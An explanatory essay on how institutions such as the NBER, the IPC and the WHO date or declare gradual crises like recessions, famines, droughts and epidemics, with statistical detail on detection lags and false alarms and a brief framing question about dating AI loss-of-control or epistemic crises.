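# How institutions declare slow crises: recessions, famines, droughts, and whether AI crises could be dated the same way

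## What it takes to turn a continuous measure into a declared event

Recessions, famines and droughts build up over weeks, months or years, and no single event starts them. People track them with continuous indicators, which are repeatedly measured quantities that can change by any amount, such as employment, rainfall or the death rate. An indicator may recover a little before getting worse again. At some point an institution says that a crisis is under way, or that one began in a particular month, and governments, aid agencies and researchers treat the matter as settled. An institution with that standing is a declaration body. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, declares recessions. For famine, the world relies on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an international scale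 that grades acute hunger in five phases.

Two harms feared from AI could develop gradually, as recessions, famines and droughts do. One is a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems (published definitions differ). The other is an epistemic crisis, a serious decline in a society's ability to establish and agree on what is true. Whether anyone could date either one depends a good deal on how people date the older kinds of crisis.

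### Why a gradual process has no starting point

*The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), the glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a slow-onset disaster as one that "emerges gradually over time", and gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. Dating such events raises an old problem that philosophers call the sorites paradox. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, yet removing enough grains one at a time leaves a single grain, which is not a heap. Similarly, job losses can add up to a recession although no single loss seems to make the difference. Some philosophers, the epistemicists, hold that a sharp boundary exists but that we cannot discover where it lies. Even if they are right, a committee that has to publish a month must pick a boundary, and it could reasonably have picked another.

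The indicators of a single crisis move at different speeds. The US Geological Survey's *When does a drought begin and end?* describes the order for drought. Rainfall records show it first, and soil moisture can begin to fall soon afterwards. Streams and reservoirs may take weeks or months to respond, and water levels in wells may take a year or more. A farmer who depends on rain and a town that pumps groundwater could therefore date the same drought a year apart, both with good evidence. Short wet spells can also interrupt a drought, as Angel points out in *What is Drought?*, an explainer from the Illinois state climatologist's office, which makes its end as hard to date as its beginning.

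Unlike a drought, an earthquake has a date that everyone can agree on, even though its deaths seem to result mainly from decades of poverty and bad building. Some disaster researchers object to the whole division between slow and sudden disasters because of those slow causes.

Where no body has the job of declaring a crisis, it tends to go unrecognised until a striking incident. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call these cases "creeping crises". AIDS had been killing Americans for years, but the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had warned about organised crime for years, and politicians made it a priority after a gunman killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam house in September 2019. In Boin and colleagues' account, a threat and the attention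 paid to it both develop over time, but not necessarily together. A date based on attention therefore marks when the news became impossible to ignore, whereas a declaration body can date the crisis by its harm, if it has a measure of that harm.

### Why institutions need a date anyway

Researchers need official start dates to judge whether a recession warning came early or late. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) scores a statistical warning signal by the gap between the date of the warning and the recession's official start date. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) does the same for the United States, using the NBER's start dates. People who count disaster losses have trouble because they lack such dates. UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events*, a report on a workshop held shortly before the COP28 climate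 conference, says that the impact of slow-onset events is hard to assess because they have no clear start or end. For example, adding up the losses from desertification requires someone to decide which years to include.

A clear threshold is needed even more when declaring an event triggers financial aid. An explainer from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln describes an Australian policy that gave farmers aid only in "exceptional" drought, beyond what a farmer should expect to manage as a normal risk. Before the policy defined drought that closely, some farmers in semi-arid districts claimed drought assistance every few years. Dry years are normal in a dry country, so a scheme that doesn't distinguish them from disasters will end up paying for both.

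A date is legally necessary because emergency powers have to take effect at some moment, and the people subject to them want to know when.

### Dating, classifying and triggering

The word "declare" covers three acts that are easy to run together.

Dating a past crisis means looking back over data from a completed period and naming the month the crisis began. That month is the onset date, and the time between it and the public announcement is the declaration lag. The NBER committee dates recessions this way, and because it is dating past events, it can wait for better figures.

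Classifying a present state means saying which category a place is in now, as the IPC does when it puts a district in one of its five phases. Analysts have to report the phase while it still describes the district, so they work with whatever data they have. A later round can put the district in a different phase.

A declaration that triggers an emergency power has consequences of its own. On 17 May 2026 the Director-General of the World Health Organization determined that an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was a public health emergency of international concern, a legal category under the International Health Regulations. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out his reasons. Ituri province had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases in Kampala. WHO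 acknowledged "significant uncertainties" about the true number of infections, but eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to an outbreak much larger than the one on record. The Director-General made the determination without waiting for a firmer count.

The three acts require different balances between speed and certainty. A historian can be wrong for a year without doing much damage, but a health official who waits a year to be certain may do a great deal. Whether an institution was too slow or too hasty therefore depends partly on which act it was performing.

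### The choices every body makes

A small British welfare payment illustrates all the design choices. Under the government's guide, *Cold Weather Payment*, people on certain benefits get £25 when the average temperature in their area is zero degrees Celsius or below over seven consecutive days.

The indicator is the average of the mean daily temperature over seven days, according to the legal wording in CPAG's welfare-rights guide *Cold weather payments*, so a week can still qualify with one mild day if the other six are cold enough. The threshold, the value at which the category changes, is zero, and the minimum duration is a week. The geographic unit is the area around a weather station, and BBC's *What are cold weather payments and who can get them?* explains that the station nearest to the claimant's postcode counts. Officials wrote the rule in advance, so each case depends only on the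 temperature readings and nobody has to make a decision on the day. Payment is automatic for each qualifying week, but only between 1 November 2025 and 31 March 2026.

The weather doesn't determine any of these choices. A threshold of one degree, or a minimum of five days, would describe cold equally well, but different people would be paid. Scotland has dropped the declaration. People on low incomes there may get an annual winter heating payment whatever the temperature, which avoids disputes about thresholds but also means they are paid in mild winters.

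At the other extreme, the WHO's definition of an emergency contains no case threshold. An event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and call for a coordinated international response. The Director-General decides whether it meets these conditions, normally after advice from an expert committee. In May 2026 he declared an emergency without that advice, the first time this had happened, according to the news site Health Policy Watch. Advice to governments followed, including exit screening at airports in the affected countries and a warning against closing borders. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) issued temporary recommendations five days later. The Director-General found that the outbreak did not meet the definition of a pandemic emergency, a higher category in the Regulations.

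A body must also decide what to do when its data change. The WHO's statement first reported a laboratory-confirmed case in Kinshasa, but the organisation corrected it the same day because a second test had come back negative. This was a small retrospective revision, meaning a later change to the data or to the declared date or category. The emergency declaration stood, but with a fixed threshold, a difference of one case can change the outcome.

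### Lag against false alarms

A false alarm is a declaration or signal of a crisis that did not occur. A body can have fewer of them if it waits for more evidence, but its declarations will then come later. The cold-weather rule strongly favours speed, since a forecast of seven cold days is enough, and some households may receive £25 for a cold week that never arrives. An error of £25 hardly matters, but for larger decisions it helps to know how much delay it takes to reduce false alarms, which a made-up example can show.

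Suppose a monthly indicator follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal times. When a crisis begins, the mean falls to −1 and stays there. The body declares a crisis after k consecutive months below −0.5. The chance p that a month falls below −0.5 is about 0.31 in normal times and about 0.69 after onset. One low month is therefore weak evidence of a crisis, so the body requires several in a row.

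The mean wait for k low months in a row is

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p))

a result that Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, rederives and checks against the probability textbook of William Feller. It is easy to see where it comes from. To get k low months the body first needs k − 1 of them, and then one month more. With probability p that month is low too and the run is complete. Otherwise the count goes back to zero. If W(k) is the mean wait, then each attempt takes W(k − 1) + 1 months and succeeds with probability p, so W(k) = (W(k − 1) + 1)/p. Starting from W(0) = 0, this adds up to 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ, which is the formula written out.

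The formula gives the mean time between false alarms when p is 0.31, and the mean time from onset to declaration when p is 0.69.

| Low months required (k) | Months between false alarms | Months from onset to declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 158 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 516 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 1,675 | 26.4 |

A three-month rule detects a crisis in about half a year but gives a false alarm every four years. If real crises come once a decade, that is roughly five false declarations for every two true ones. A six-month rule gives a false alarm only about once in 140 years, but it takes more than two years to detect a crisis. If a crisis lasted only twelve months, the three-month rule would catch it about nine times in ten, and the six-month rule less than a third of the time. Actual declarations would come later than these figures suggest, because the figures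 assume that the declaring body sees each month's number immediately and announces its finding the same day.

They also assume that the months are independent, so that a low March doesn't change the chance of a low April, which is rarely true of economic and climate data. Suppose that 31% of normal months are still low, but a low month has a 60% chance of following another low month. Runs of low months then occur by chance more often, and the three-month rule gives a false alarm about every 20 months instead of every 48. With the same persistence after onset, detection is hardly any quicker. To get false alarms back below one in 48 months, the body would have to require five low months, and detection would then take about a year. Factory quality control has the same problem. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) held false alarms to an average of one per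 200 samples and found that strong correlation between successive measurements generally made a real shift slower to detect.

Counting low months is crude because it treats −0.6 and −3 alike. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys better methods, and the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the example above, it is a running total. Each month the body adds the amount by which the indicator fell below −0.5, or subtracts the amount by which it stayed above, and never lets the total go below zero. It declares a crisis when the total passes a set level. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with one false alarm in 1,675 months would take 11 or 12 months to find the crisis, while the six-month rule would take 26 with the same data.

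A CUSUM still has to trade speed against false alarms, however. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean of a series shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. A CUSUM with its alarm level at 2 detects the shift 60 observations late. Lowering the level to 1 would speed up detection, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112. They also report a mathematical lower limit on the delay. When false alarms are rare, even the best possible method needs a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time between them, divided by a measure of how different the data look before and after the change. For the made-up indicator, making false alarms ten times rarer adds at least four or five months of delay, and it would add far more if a crisis barely shifted the indicator.

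*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds a related tradeoff in actual recessions, between early and consistent signals. It identifies 1,844,564 "perfect" classifiers, statistical rules that detect every recession in the historical sample with no false alarms. The most consistent rule's signals came, on average, within about two days of a recession's start, with a standard deviation of 2.7 months. The earliest rule's signals came more than 17 years ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 13 years, which makes them useless as warnings. Because so many rules fit the past perfectly, there is also reason not to rely too heavily on any one of them for the next recession.

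A body can ease the trade-off between speed and false alarms by issuing an early warning and then a formal declaration. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* rates its classifiers separately on how soon they give a possible signal and how soon they reach certainty that a recession has started. In the made-up example, a body could publish a warning after two low months and a declaration after five. The warning would come three or four months into a crisis, and the declaration more than a year after that. In normal times, a false warning would come about once every 14 months and a false declaration about once every 43 years.

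## How the NBER committee dates American recessions

The NBER published its first list of recessions in 1929, for its own research. Wesley Clair Mitchell, its first research director, wanted to compare how prices, inventories and construction behaved in good times and bad, so he needed to date when each began and ended. The list gradually became official. In 1961 the US Department of Commerce began printing the NBER's dates in a monthly bulletin, without endorsing them, and the federal government publishes no competing list.

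An NBER committee has dated American recessions since 1978. The NBER's president appoints its members, all experts in macroeconomics and business cycles, after consulting the committee's chair and the chair of the NBER's board, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, last revised in October 2025. Robert Hall of Stanford University chaired the committee for 46 years, until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024. Nobody in government has a vote. Christina Romer resigned from the committee in November 2008 after President-elect Obama chose her to head his Council of Economic Advisers, three days before the committee met to decide whether the country was in a recession.

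The committee's authority comes from other people's willingness to use its dates. In *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (Belfer Center, 2020), Jeffrey Frankel, a Harvard economist and former committee member, quotes the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that calculates gross domestic product (GDP). The BEA calls the naming of recessions "the province of a committee of experts" at the NBER. Christina Romer and David Romer, who were both members when they wrote the history *NBER Business Cycle Dating* (2019), argue that having one body set the dates stops people from picking dates to suit their own agendas. That is mostly true, although the White House picked its own date in 2004.

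### Depth, diffusion and duration

The NBER defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee calls these criteria depth, diffusion and duration, and the NBER has never set a numerical threshold for any of them. Each must be met to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another.

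A recession runs from a peak, the month in which economic activity stops rising, to a trough, the month in which it stops falling. The dates therefore describe the direction of the economy, not how well people are doing. The recession that followed the December 2007 peak ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its old peak until May 2014, nearly five years later.

To find the month of a peak or trough, the committee looks mainly at six monthly series. Those measured in dollars are adjusted for inflation.

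| Monthly series | What it counts | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm payroll employment | Jobs, from a large survey of employers | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Household-survey employment | People in work, from a survey of households | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Personal income less transfers | Income, leaving out payments such as government benefits | BEA |
| Personal consumption expenditures | Consumer spending | BEA |
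| Manufacturing and trade sales | Sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers | BEA |
| Industrial production | Output of factories, mines and utilities | Federal Reserve |

The committee gives the series no fixed weights. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, its standing explanation of the method, says that in recent decades the committee has relied most on payroll employment and on income less transfers. In its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement November 26, 2001*, the committee gave GDP relatively little weight because GDP is quarterly and the BEA keeps revising it. But in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008*, it regarded GDP as the single best measure of activity.

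Weights matter because the series rarely peak together. Employment kept rising for 11 months after November 1973, the month from which the committee dates that recession. Real sales had been falling for ten months before the peak of January 1980. Hall's *The business cycle dating process* describes the same difficulty in 1990. Employment peaked in June, income in July, sales in August and industrial production in September. The committee chose July, which Hall called "a reasonable compromise". He argued that income and employment cover the whole economy, so two more months of growth in industrial production shouldn't decide the date.

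Before it picks a month, the committee has to be sure that there was a recession at all. It asks whether the episode would still qualify as one if the economy had turned around immediately after the latest figures. If not, the committee waits. In 2001 it was unsure until it had the October figures, the first to reflect the attacks of 11 September. By then employment had fallen about 0.7%, compared with an average of 1.1% in the previous six recessions, and industrial production had fallen by close to 6%, more than its average fall of 4.6%.

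Like requiring a minimum number of low months, this test reduces false alarms, but it depends on how much damage has already happened. The committee also refuses to use forecasts, as it explained in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement April 12, 2010*, so a recession that every economist expects doesn't count until enough of it has taken place.

The committee also keeps a quarterly chronology, in which GDP plays a much larger part. It gives equal weight to GDP and gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same production by adding up what people and firms earn from it. The two totals should be equal because every sale is income for somebody, but the BEA estimates them from separate data and they differ, sometimes enough to make the date of a peak unclear. The committee chooses the quarter separately from the month, and the peak month can fall outside the peak quarter.

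### Twelve announcements

The NBER publishes its own record of how long it took to announce each turning point since 1980. The lags are in months.

| Recession | Peak | Announced | Lag | Trough | Announced | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | January 1980 | 3 June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 8 July 1981 | 12 |
| 1981–82 | July 1981 | 6 January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 July 1983 | 8 |
| 1990–91 | July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | 22 December 1992 | 21 |
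| 2001 | March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 17 July 2003 | 20 |
| 2007–09 | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 |
| 2020 | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 |

On average, the committee announces a peak about 7.3 months after it occurs and a trough about 15.2 months after. American recessions are short, so three of the six were over or nearly over when the committee announced that they had begun. The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 had already ended, and the 2001 recession was in its last month. The committee announced the end of the 1980 recession in July 1981, which turned out to be the peak before the next one.

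The committee takes longer to declare troughs because it has to be confident that any later downturn would be a new recession, not a continuation of the old one. Employment makes this harder to judge because it often keeps falling after output has started to rise. Payrolls kept shrinking for 21 months after the trough of November 2001. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 17, 2003* explains that the committee decided to wait until GDP was well above its pre-recession level before declaring that trough.

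The committee was just as cautious after the financial crisis. When it met in April 2010, most indicators had turned up, but it declined to name a trough because many of the figures were preliminary. It waited for the BEA's revisions of July and August. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement September 20, 2010* reports that industrial production, real sales and most estimates of monthly GDP bottomed out in June 2009, income and hours worked in October, and both measures of employment in December. The committee chose June because GDP and GDI had grown strongly in the last quarter of 2009, so no month in that quarter could be the low point.

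### December 2007

The committee posted its memo on method on 7 January 2008. It later determined that the expansion had ended in December 2007. In January there was hardly any decline to judge, and the evidence remained limited for the next six months. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* gives the figures that the committee eventually used.

Payroll employment peaked in December 2007 and fell every month afterwards. Income less transfers peaked in the same month, then fluctuated just below that level until June. Industrial production fell from January to May and rose a little in June and July. Real sales by manufacturers and traders kept growing until June. GDP dipped in the last quarter of 2007, then rose in both of the next two quarters. GDI had peaked in the third quarter of 2007, but also rose slightly in the spring of 2008. A committee that declared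 a recession in July 2008 would have had little evidence beyond falling employment. If growth had then resumed, people might now remember the first half of 2008 as a slowdown.

The evidence of a recession became conclusive in the autumn of 2008. By October industrial production was 4.7% below its January level, about the average fall in the recessions that the committee had used as a benchmark in 2001. Income was falling, and consumer spending had dropped sharply. The committee met by conference call on 28 November and announced on 1 December that a recession had begun, eleven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

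Choosing the month was easier than deciding that there had been a recession. The main monthly series had peaked at various times between November 2007 and June 2008, but the two that the committee trusted most had both peaked in December 2007. The figures available at the time showed GDP higher in the first half of 2008 than at the end of 2007, but the committee called GDP's movements ambiguous and relied on the other evidence. If it had followed the familiar rule that a recession means two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, it would have had to wait another year and a half for the GDP revision that met this test, as Frankel points out in a Belfer Center post.

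Ten days after the announcement, the committee corrected it, replacing its own inflation adjustment for the sales series with the BEA's. The correction did not change the date. In April 2010 the committee rechecked the peak against newer data and reaffirmed it.

### February 2020

In the spring of 2020 the committee did not need to wait for the damage to accumulate, because employment, income and consumer spending all fell steeply after February. Frankel wrote that the data led to the same conclusion as "looking out the window".

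The committee still had to deal with some misleading data. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* explains that the payroll survey counts furloughed workers as employed if their employer is still paying them. The survey also covers only the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, and much of the collapse in employment in March 2020 came later. The committee therefore looked at the household survey, which does not count people on paid furlough as employed. It also drew on new claims for unemployment insurance, which it normally gives little weight. A fixed formula written in 2019 would have used the payroll figures without accounting for these problems.

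The weakest part of the case for calling the 2020 downturn a recession was its duration. In 2008 the committee had defined a recession as a decline "lasting more than a few months". Its June 2020 announcement left those words out of the opening definition, then brought them back near the end to explain why this case was an exception. The committee reasoned that jobs and output had fallen so far and so widely that the episode should count as a recession however brief it proved to be. It lasted two months, making it the shortest on record, while the previous shortest, in 1980, had lasted six.

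A critic could reasonably object that the committee changed the test to fit the case, since two months is not "more than a few" in ordinary English. But it would have been absurd not to call the loss of more than 20 million jobs in a single month a recession, and the committee said openly that it was relaxing the duration criterion. The NBER now uses 2020 as its standard example of a recession deep enough to make up for being short.

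The four-month lag was the committee's shortest, mostly because the fall was so large. In 2008 the economy took most of a year to shrink enough to put a recession beyond doubt, but in 2020 it shrank far more in two months. The quarterly peak was the last quarter of 2019, one quarter before the one containing the monthly peak, because March was so bad that it pulled the whole first quarter of 2020 below the previous quarter.

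The 15-month wait for the trough announcement is more surprising, because every indicator the committee considered pointed clearly to April 2020, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021*. The committee had to decide whether a new downturn would count as a second recession, and that depended on how long and how strong the recovery was. Much of the lag in the committee's record comes from this kind of question, so faster statistics would only partly shorten it.

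### Revised data and unrevised dates

The committee has never changed a date it announced since it began work in 1978, although the underlying data have been revised a great deal. The March 2001 peak shows how poorly an announced date can fit the revised data.

When the committee dated the peak to March 2001, payroll employment appeared to have peaked that month and income had not peaked at all. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement October 21, 2003* put the employment peak in February 2001. The White House dated the start of the recession to 2000 in its 2004 *Economic Report of the President*, in a passage reproduced in *With revised data, when did the last recession begin?*, a 2006 post on Econbrowser, a blog by academic economists. In the revised figures, income had peaked in October 2000, and industrial production and sales in June 2000. The original data had shown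 287,000 new jobs between December 2000 and March 2001, and the revisions removed more than two-thirds of that growth. The White House economists took the median peak of five series, October 2000, and used the fourth quarter of 2000 as the start of the recession throughout their chapter.

That choice was politically convenient for George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001 and was running for re-election in 2004, because a recession that began in 2000 would have begun under Bill Clinton. Gongloff (2004), in *Did recession begin in 2000?*, reported that the committee was considering moving the start to as early as November 2000. An NBER spokeswoman told him that the discussion was about new data, a private firm's estimate of monthly GDP, and had no political motive. She added that neither president deserved the blame for a cyclical recession.

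The committee did not change the date, and later figures make that decision look wise. Econbrowser re-examined the data in August 2006 and found that income less transfers peaked in March 2001, the month the committee had chosen as the recession's start. Part of the difference from the White House's October date may come from the price index the blog used. Even so, if the committee had moved its date in 2004, it might have faced a good argument for moving it back two years later.

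Revisions continue to change the evidence on the state of the economy. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), posted in late November, reports two that arrived close together. The Federal Reserve's annual revision lowered industrial production and manufacturing production by about 1.4 percentage points relative to January 2025. The BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 by 0.9 points, to an annual rate of 4.2%. Industrial production moved closer to the weaker employment figures, while the gap between employment and GDP remained. Anyone judging the economy a month earlier would have weighed these series differently. The committee had not announced a new peak, so it had no decision to reverse.

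### What the Romers found in the older dates

Before 1978 the NBER did revise its dates. Its researchers often published new dates in a book with little explanation, so Romer and Romer had to do what they describe as detective work to piece together the history.

The dates up to 1927 are the least well supported. Mitchell's team started from written accounts of business conditions, which the NBER had collected in a volume of annals, then adjusted the dates using a few indexes of business activity. Those indexes measured activity relative to its long-run trend, which tends to put peaks earlier and troughs later than measuring the level of activity would. Mitchell and his colleague Arthur Burns admitted in 1946 that most of the dates had been "originally fixed in something of a hurry".

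The corrections that followed were small. In 1961 the NBER published five changes to its interwar dates. One moved the 1938 trough from May to June, after statisticians had revised the series behind the May date. A 1975 review shifted three peaks by a month each and moved the 1954 trough from August to May. The Romers suspect that the 1975 changes came mostly from a new choice of series. They know of no other revisions.

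They also asked whether recessions are real or just arbitrary slices of a smooth process. They fed postwar GDP growth into a statistical model that sorts quarters into two states without specifying in advance what the states look like. In one state the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.9%, and in the other it shrank at 1.6%. The economy spent about 14% of its time in the shrinking state, averaging 3.3 quarters at a time, and those quarters closely matched the NBER's recessions. The exact start and end of a recession may be unclear, but the recession itself differs clearly from the periods before and after it. Most disputes over the modern dates are therefore about a month or a quarter, and rarely about whether a recession happened.

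Some of those quarters look doubtful. The Romers ran a similar model on economic slack, measured by how far output falls short of what the economy could produce and how far unemployment exceeds its normal rate. The NBER counts the first two quarters of 2008 as recession, but the model put the probability at 21% for the first and 43% for the second. Other indicators strengthened the case for the second. For 2001, the model put the start one quarter later than the NBER did, whereas the White House had favored an earlier start. The starts of the 1973 and 1990 recessions were also uncertain. The Romers call the exercise a first pass.

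They mainly proposed defining a recession by a large and rapid rise in slack rather than a fall in activity. In a fast-growing economy the two nearly always coincide, but in a slow-growing one activity can fall without much being wrong. Japan's GDP fell often enough between 2012 and 2018 to suggest four recessions, but unemployment drifted down the whole time. The new definition might also remove an American recession from the list. GDP fell 12.3% from 1945 to 1946 as war production stopped, yet unemployment rose only to 4%, partly because many women left the labour force, some of them unwillingly.

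The Romers also wanted the NBER to re-examine every date since the Great Depression, and to either redo the earlier dates or present them separately. They asked for rough numbers to go with words like "significant", while keeping some room for judgment. As of October 2025, the NBER still defined a recession by declining activity and had no fixed weights for its indicators.

The Romers and Frankel disagree about whether recession dates should be revised. The Romers see no more reason to freeze a recession date than an estimate of GDP, since both are meant to be the best available account of the past. Frankel thinks that changing a date after it has entered the official record would confuse people. He cites a British recession of 2011–12 that disappeared when statisticians revised GDP in 2013, so that statements politicians and researchers had made in good faith became false.

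The Romers seem right in principle, but the back-and-forth revisions to the 2001 figures suggest that a committee should let revisions settle for some years before acting on them. They also overstate their case when they write that the NBER had not seriously considered a revision in more than 40 years, given what the committee was discussing in 2004. The absence of changes to the dates since 1978 is weak evidence that they are accurate, because the committee strongly prefers to leave them alone.

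### Political pressure on the committee and its data

The committee is independent, which protects its judgment, but it doesn't collect its own data. Five of its six main series come from two federal agencies, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak job figures and large downward revisions to the previous two months. He claimed that the numbers were rigged. The bureau routinely revises its figures because some employers report late. If its staff became afraid to make revisions, the published figures could stay wrong for longer, and the committee would gain less by waiting for better data.

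The federal shutdown that autumn prevented the bureau from carrying out its household survey for October 2025, so it published no results for that month. It could collect October's payroll figures afterwards because employers keep records, but it could not interview households about a week long past. The missing month matters little for dating recessions unless the economy reached a peak or trough in it.

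The committee has also come under direct pressure. In 2022, with GDP falling and Joe Biden in office, IBJ's *There's no U.S. recession until an obscure panel of 'eggheads' says* predicted harsh criticism if the eight members did not declare a recession quickly. They never declared one. Frankel took the BEA's September 2024 revisions as confirmation that there had been no recession. The committee's slowness had kept it from declaring one by mistake.

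### Whether the dates come too late

According to Frankel's Belfer Center post, the public usually reacts to an announcement by asking what took the committee so long. The usual defence is that the committee writes a chronology and leaves warnings to others. Frankel argues that hundreds of forecasters already try to spot recessions as they happen, and that the committee would rather be definitive than fast. He adds that people who complain about the delay often want the two-quarter GDP rule instead, which can be slower. In 2020, the committee made its announcement more than seven weeks before second-quarter GDP was due on 30 July.

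The defence holds up well for economic policy, because American policymakers don't wait for the committee. Congress passed tax rebates in February 2008, nearly ten months before the committee announced that recession, and about $2 trillion in relief in March 2020, ten weeks before it announced the next one. The defence would fail if a law tied aid to the committee's finding. Under such a law, help for people who lost their jobs in the 2001 recession would have begun in the month the recession ended, and in 1991 help would have begun a month after the recession ended.

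The committee's dates affect how researchers rate faster warnings such as the Sahm rule, which is triggered by a rise in the unemployment rate. If the 2007–09 recession began in the spring of 2008, as the Romers' model may indicate, then a signal that April was on time, but researchers using the official date would score it as four months late.

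## Fixed rules and statistical models as alternatives to a committee

Economists have proposed fixed rules and statistical models as quicker and more open alternatives to the NBER committee. The models use economic data to estimate the probability of a recession. The two simplest rules signal a recession when GDP falls for two consecutive quarters or when unemployment rises by half a percentage point. Anyone can apply these rules as soon as the figures are published, but each has given a false alarm in the United States since 2022.

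### Two quarters of falling GDP

The two-quarter rule counts two consecutive quarters of falling inflation-adjusted GDP as a recession. Julius Shiskin, then head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, proposed it in a 1974 newspaper article as one of several rough tests, with others for how deep and how widespread a decline was. Journalists kept only the two-quarter test, which was the easiest to remember.

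The two-quarter rule isn't very quick. The BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after a quarter ends, so two consecutive quarters of falling GDP show up about seven months after the first one began. The NBER committee has taken 7.3 months on average to announce a peak.

The rule also fits the committee's dates poorly. The San Francisco Fed (2010) compared the two from February 1947 to November 2007. The rule missed the 2001 recession because GDP fell in two nonconsecutive quarters that year. The recessions it identified lasted seven months on average, compared with 11 in the NBER's chronology. Relaxing the rule to a single quarter made the fit worse, producing 24 recessions in a period when the NBER counted ten.

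In the summer of 2022 the two-quarter rule became a political issue. GDP had fallen in the first quarter, and many people expected it to fall again in the second. On 21 July, a week before the second-quarter figures came out, economists at the White House (2022) published a post arguing that two falling quarters were neither the official definition of a recession nor the way economists judge one. They pointed out that employers had added 1.1 million jobs in the second quarter and that unemployment had held at 3.6% for four months. The first-quarter fall had come from inventories and foreign trade, while spending by American households and businesses had grown at an annual rate of 3.0%.

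A week later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Second Quarter 2022 (Advance Estimate)* (2022) showed GDP falling at an annual rate of 0.9%, after a fall of 1.6% in the first quarter, which met the rule's definition of a recession. Akan (2022), in *What, Exactly, Is a Recession?*, an article for the right-wing Epoch Times, accused the White House of trying to redefine the word. The White House was right on the substance, because the NBER had for decades defined recessions by a broad decline in activity, but the timing of the post invited suspicion, with congressional elections coming in November.

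The committee had little precedent for such a case. Its chair, Robert Hall, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether it had ever declined to declare a recession after two negative GDP readings. GDP had also fallen for two quarters in 1947 without the NBER counting a recession, but that was three decades before the committee existed. Some economists who rejected the rule still expected a recession soon. The blog Money and Banking wrote that the country was not yet in recession but that one was "very likely over the next year", though the committee has not declared one since.

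In August 2022, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2022) reduced its estimate of that year's second-quarter fall in GDP to 0.6%. Its *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) replaced the fall with growth of 0.3%. This was the only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023 to change direction in that update. The first-quarter fall shrank to 1.0% in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series for October 2024. The Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) raised growth for the second quarter of 2022 again.

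| Figures published in | First quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 | Two-quarter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | −1.6% | −0.9% | Recession |
| August 2022 | −1.6% | −0.6% | Recession |
| Autumn 2024 | −1.0% | +0.3% | No recession |
| September 2025 | −1.0% | +0.6% | No recession |

Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the episode "a statistical illusion". That seems a little strong, because the economy had almost stopped growing. In the 2025 figures, the average of GDP and GDI, which the committee uses for its quarterly dates, grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.2% in the second. Revisions have also lowered the spending figure in the White House's defence from 3.0% to 1.7%. The current numbers are not final either, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 in its September 2026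 update.

The rule depends entirely on whether growth is above or below zero, so when growth is near zero, its result partly reflects measurement error. A fall of 0.9% at an annual rate is a fall of just over 0.2% in the quarter. Between 1996 and 2022, the BEA revised its first estimate of annualised growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points, up or down, within two months, before any of the larger annual revisions.

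### Britain's vanishing double dip

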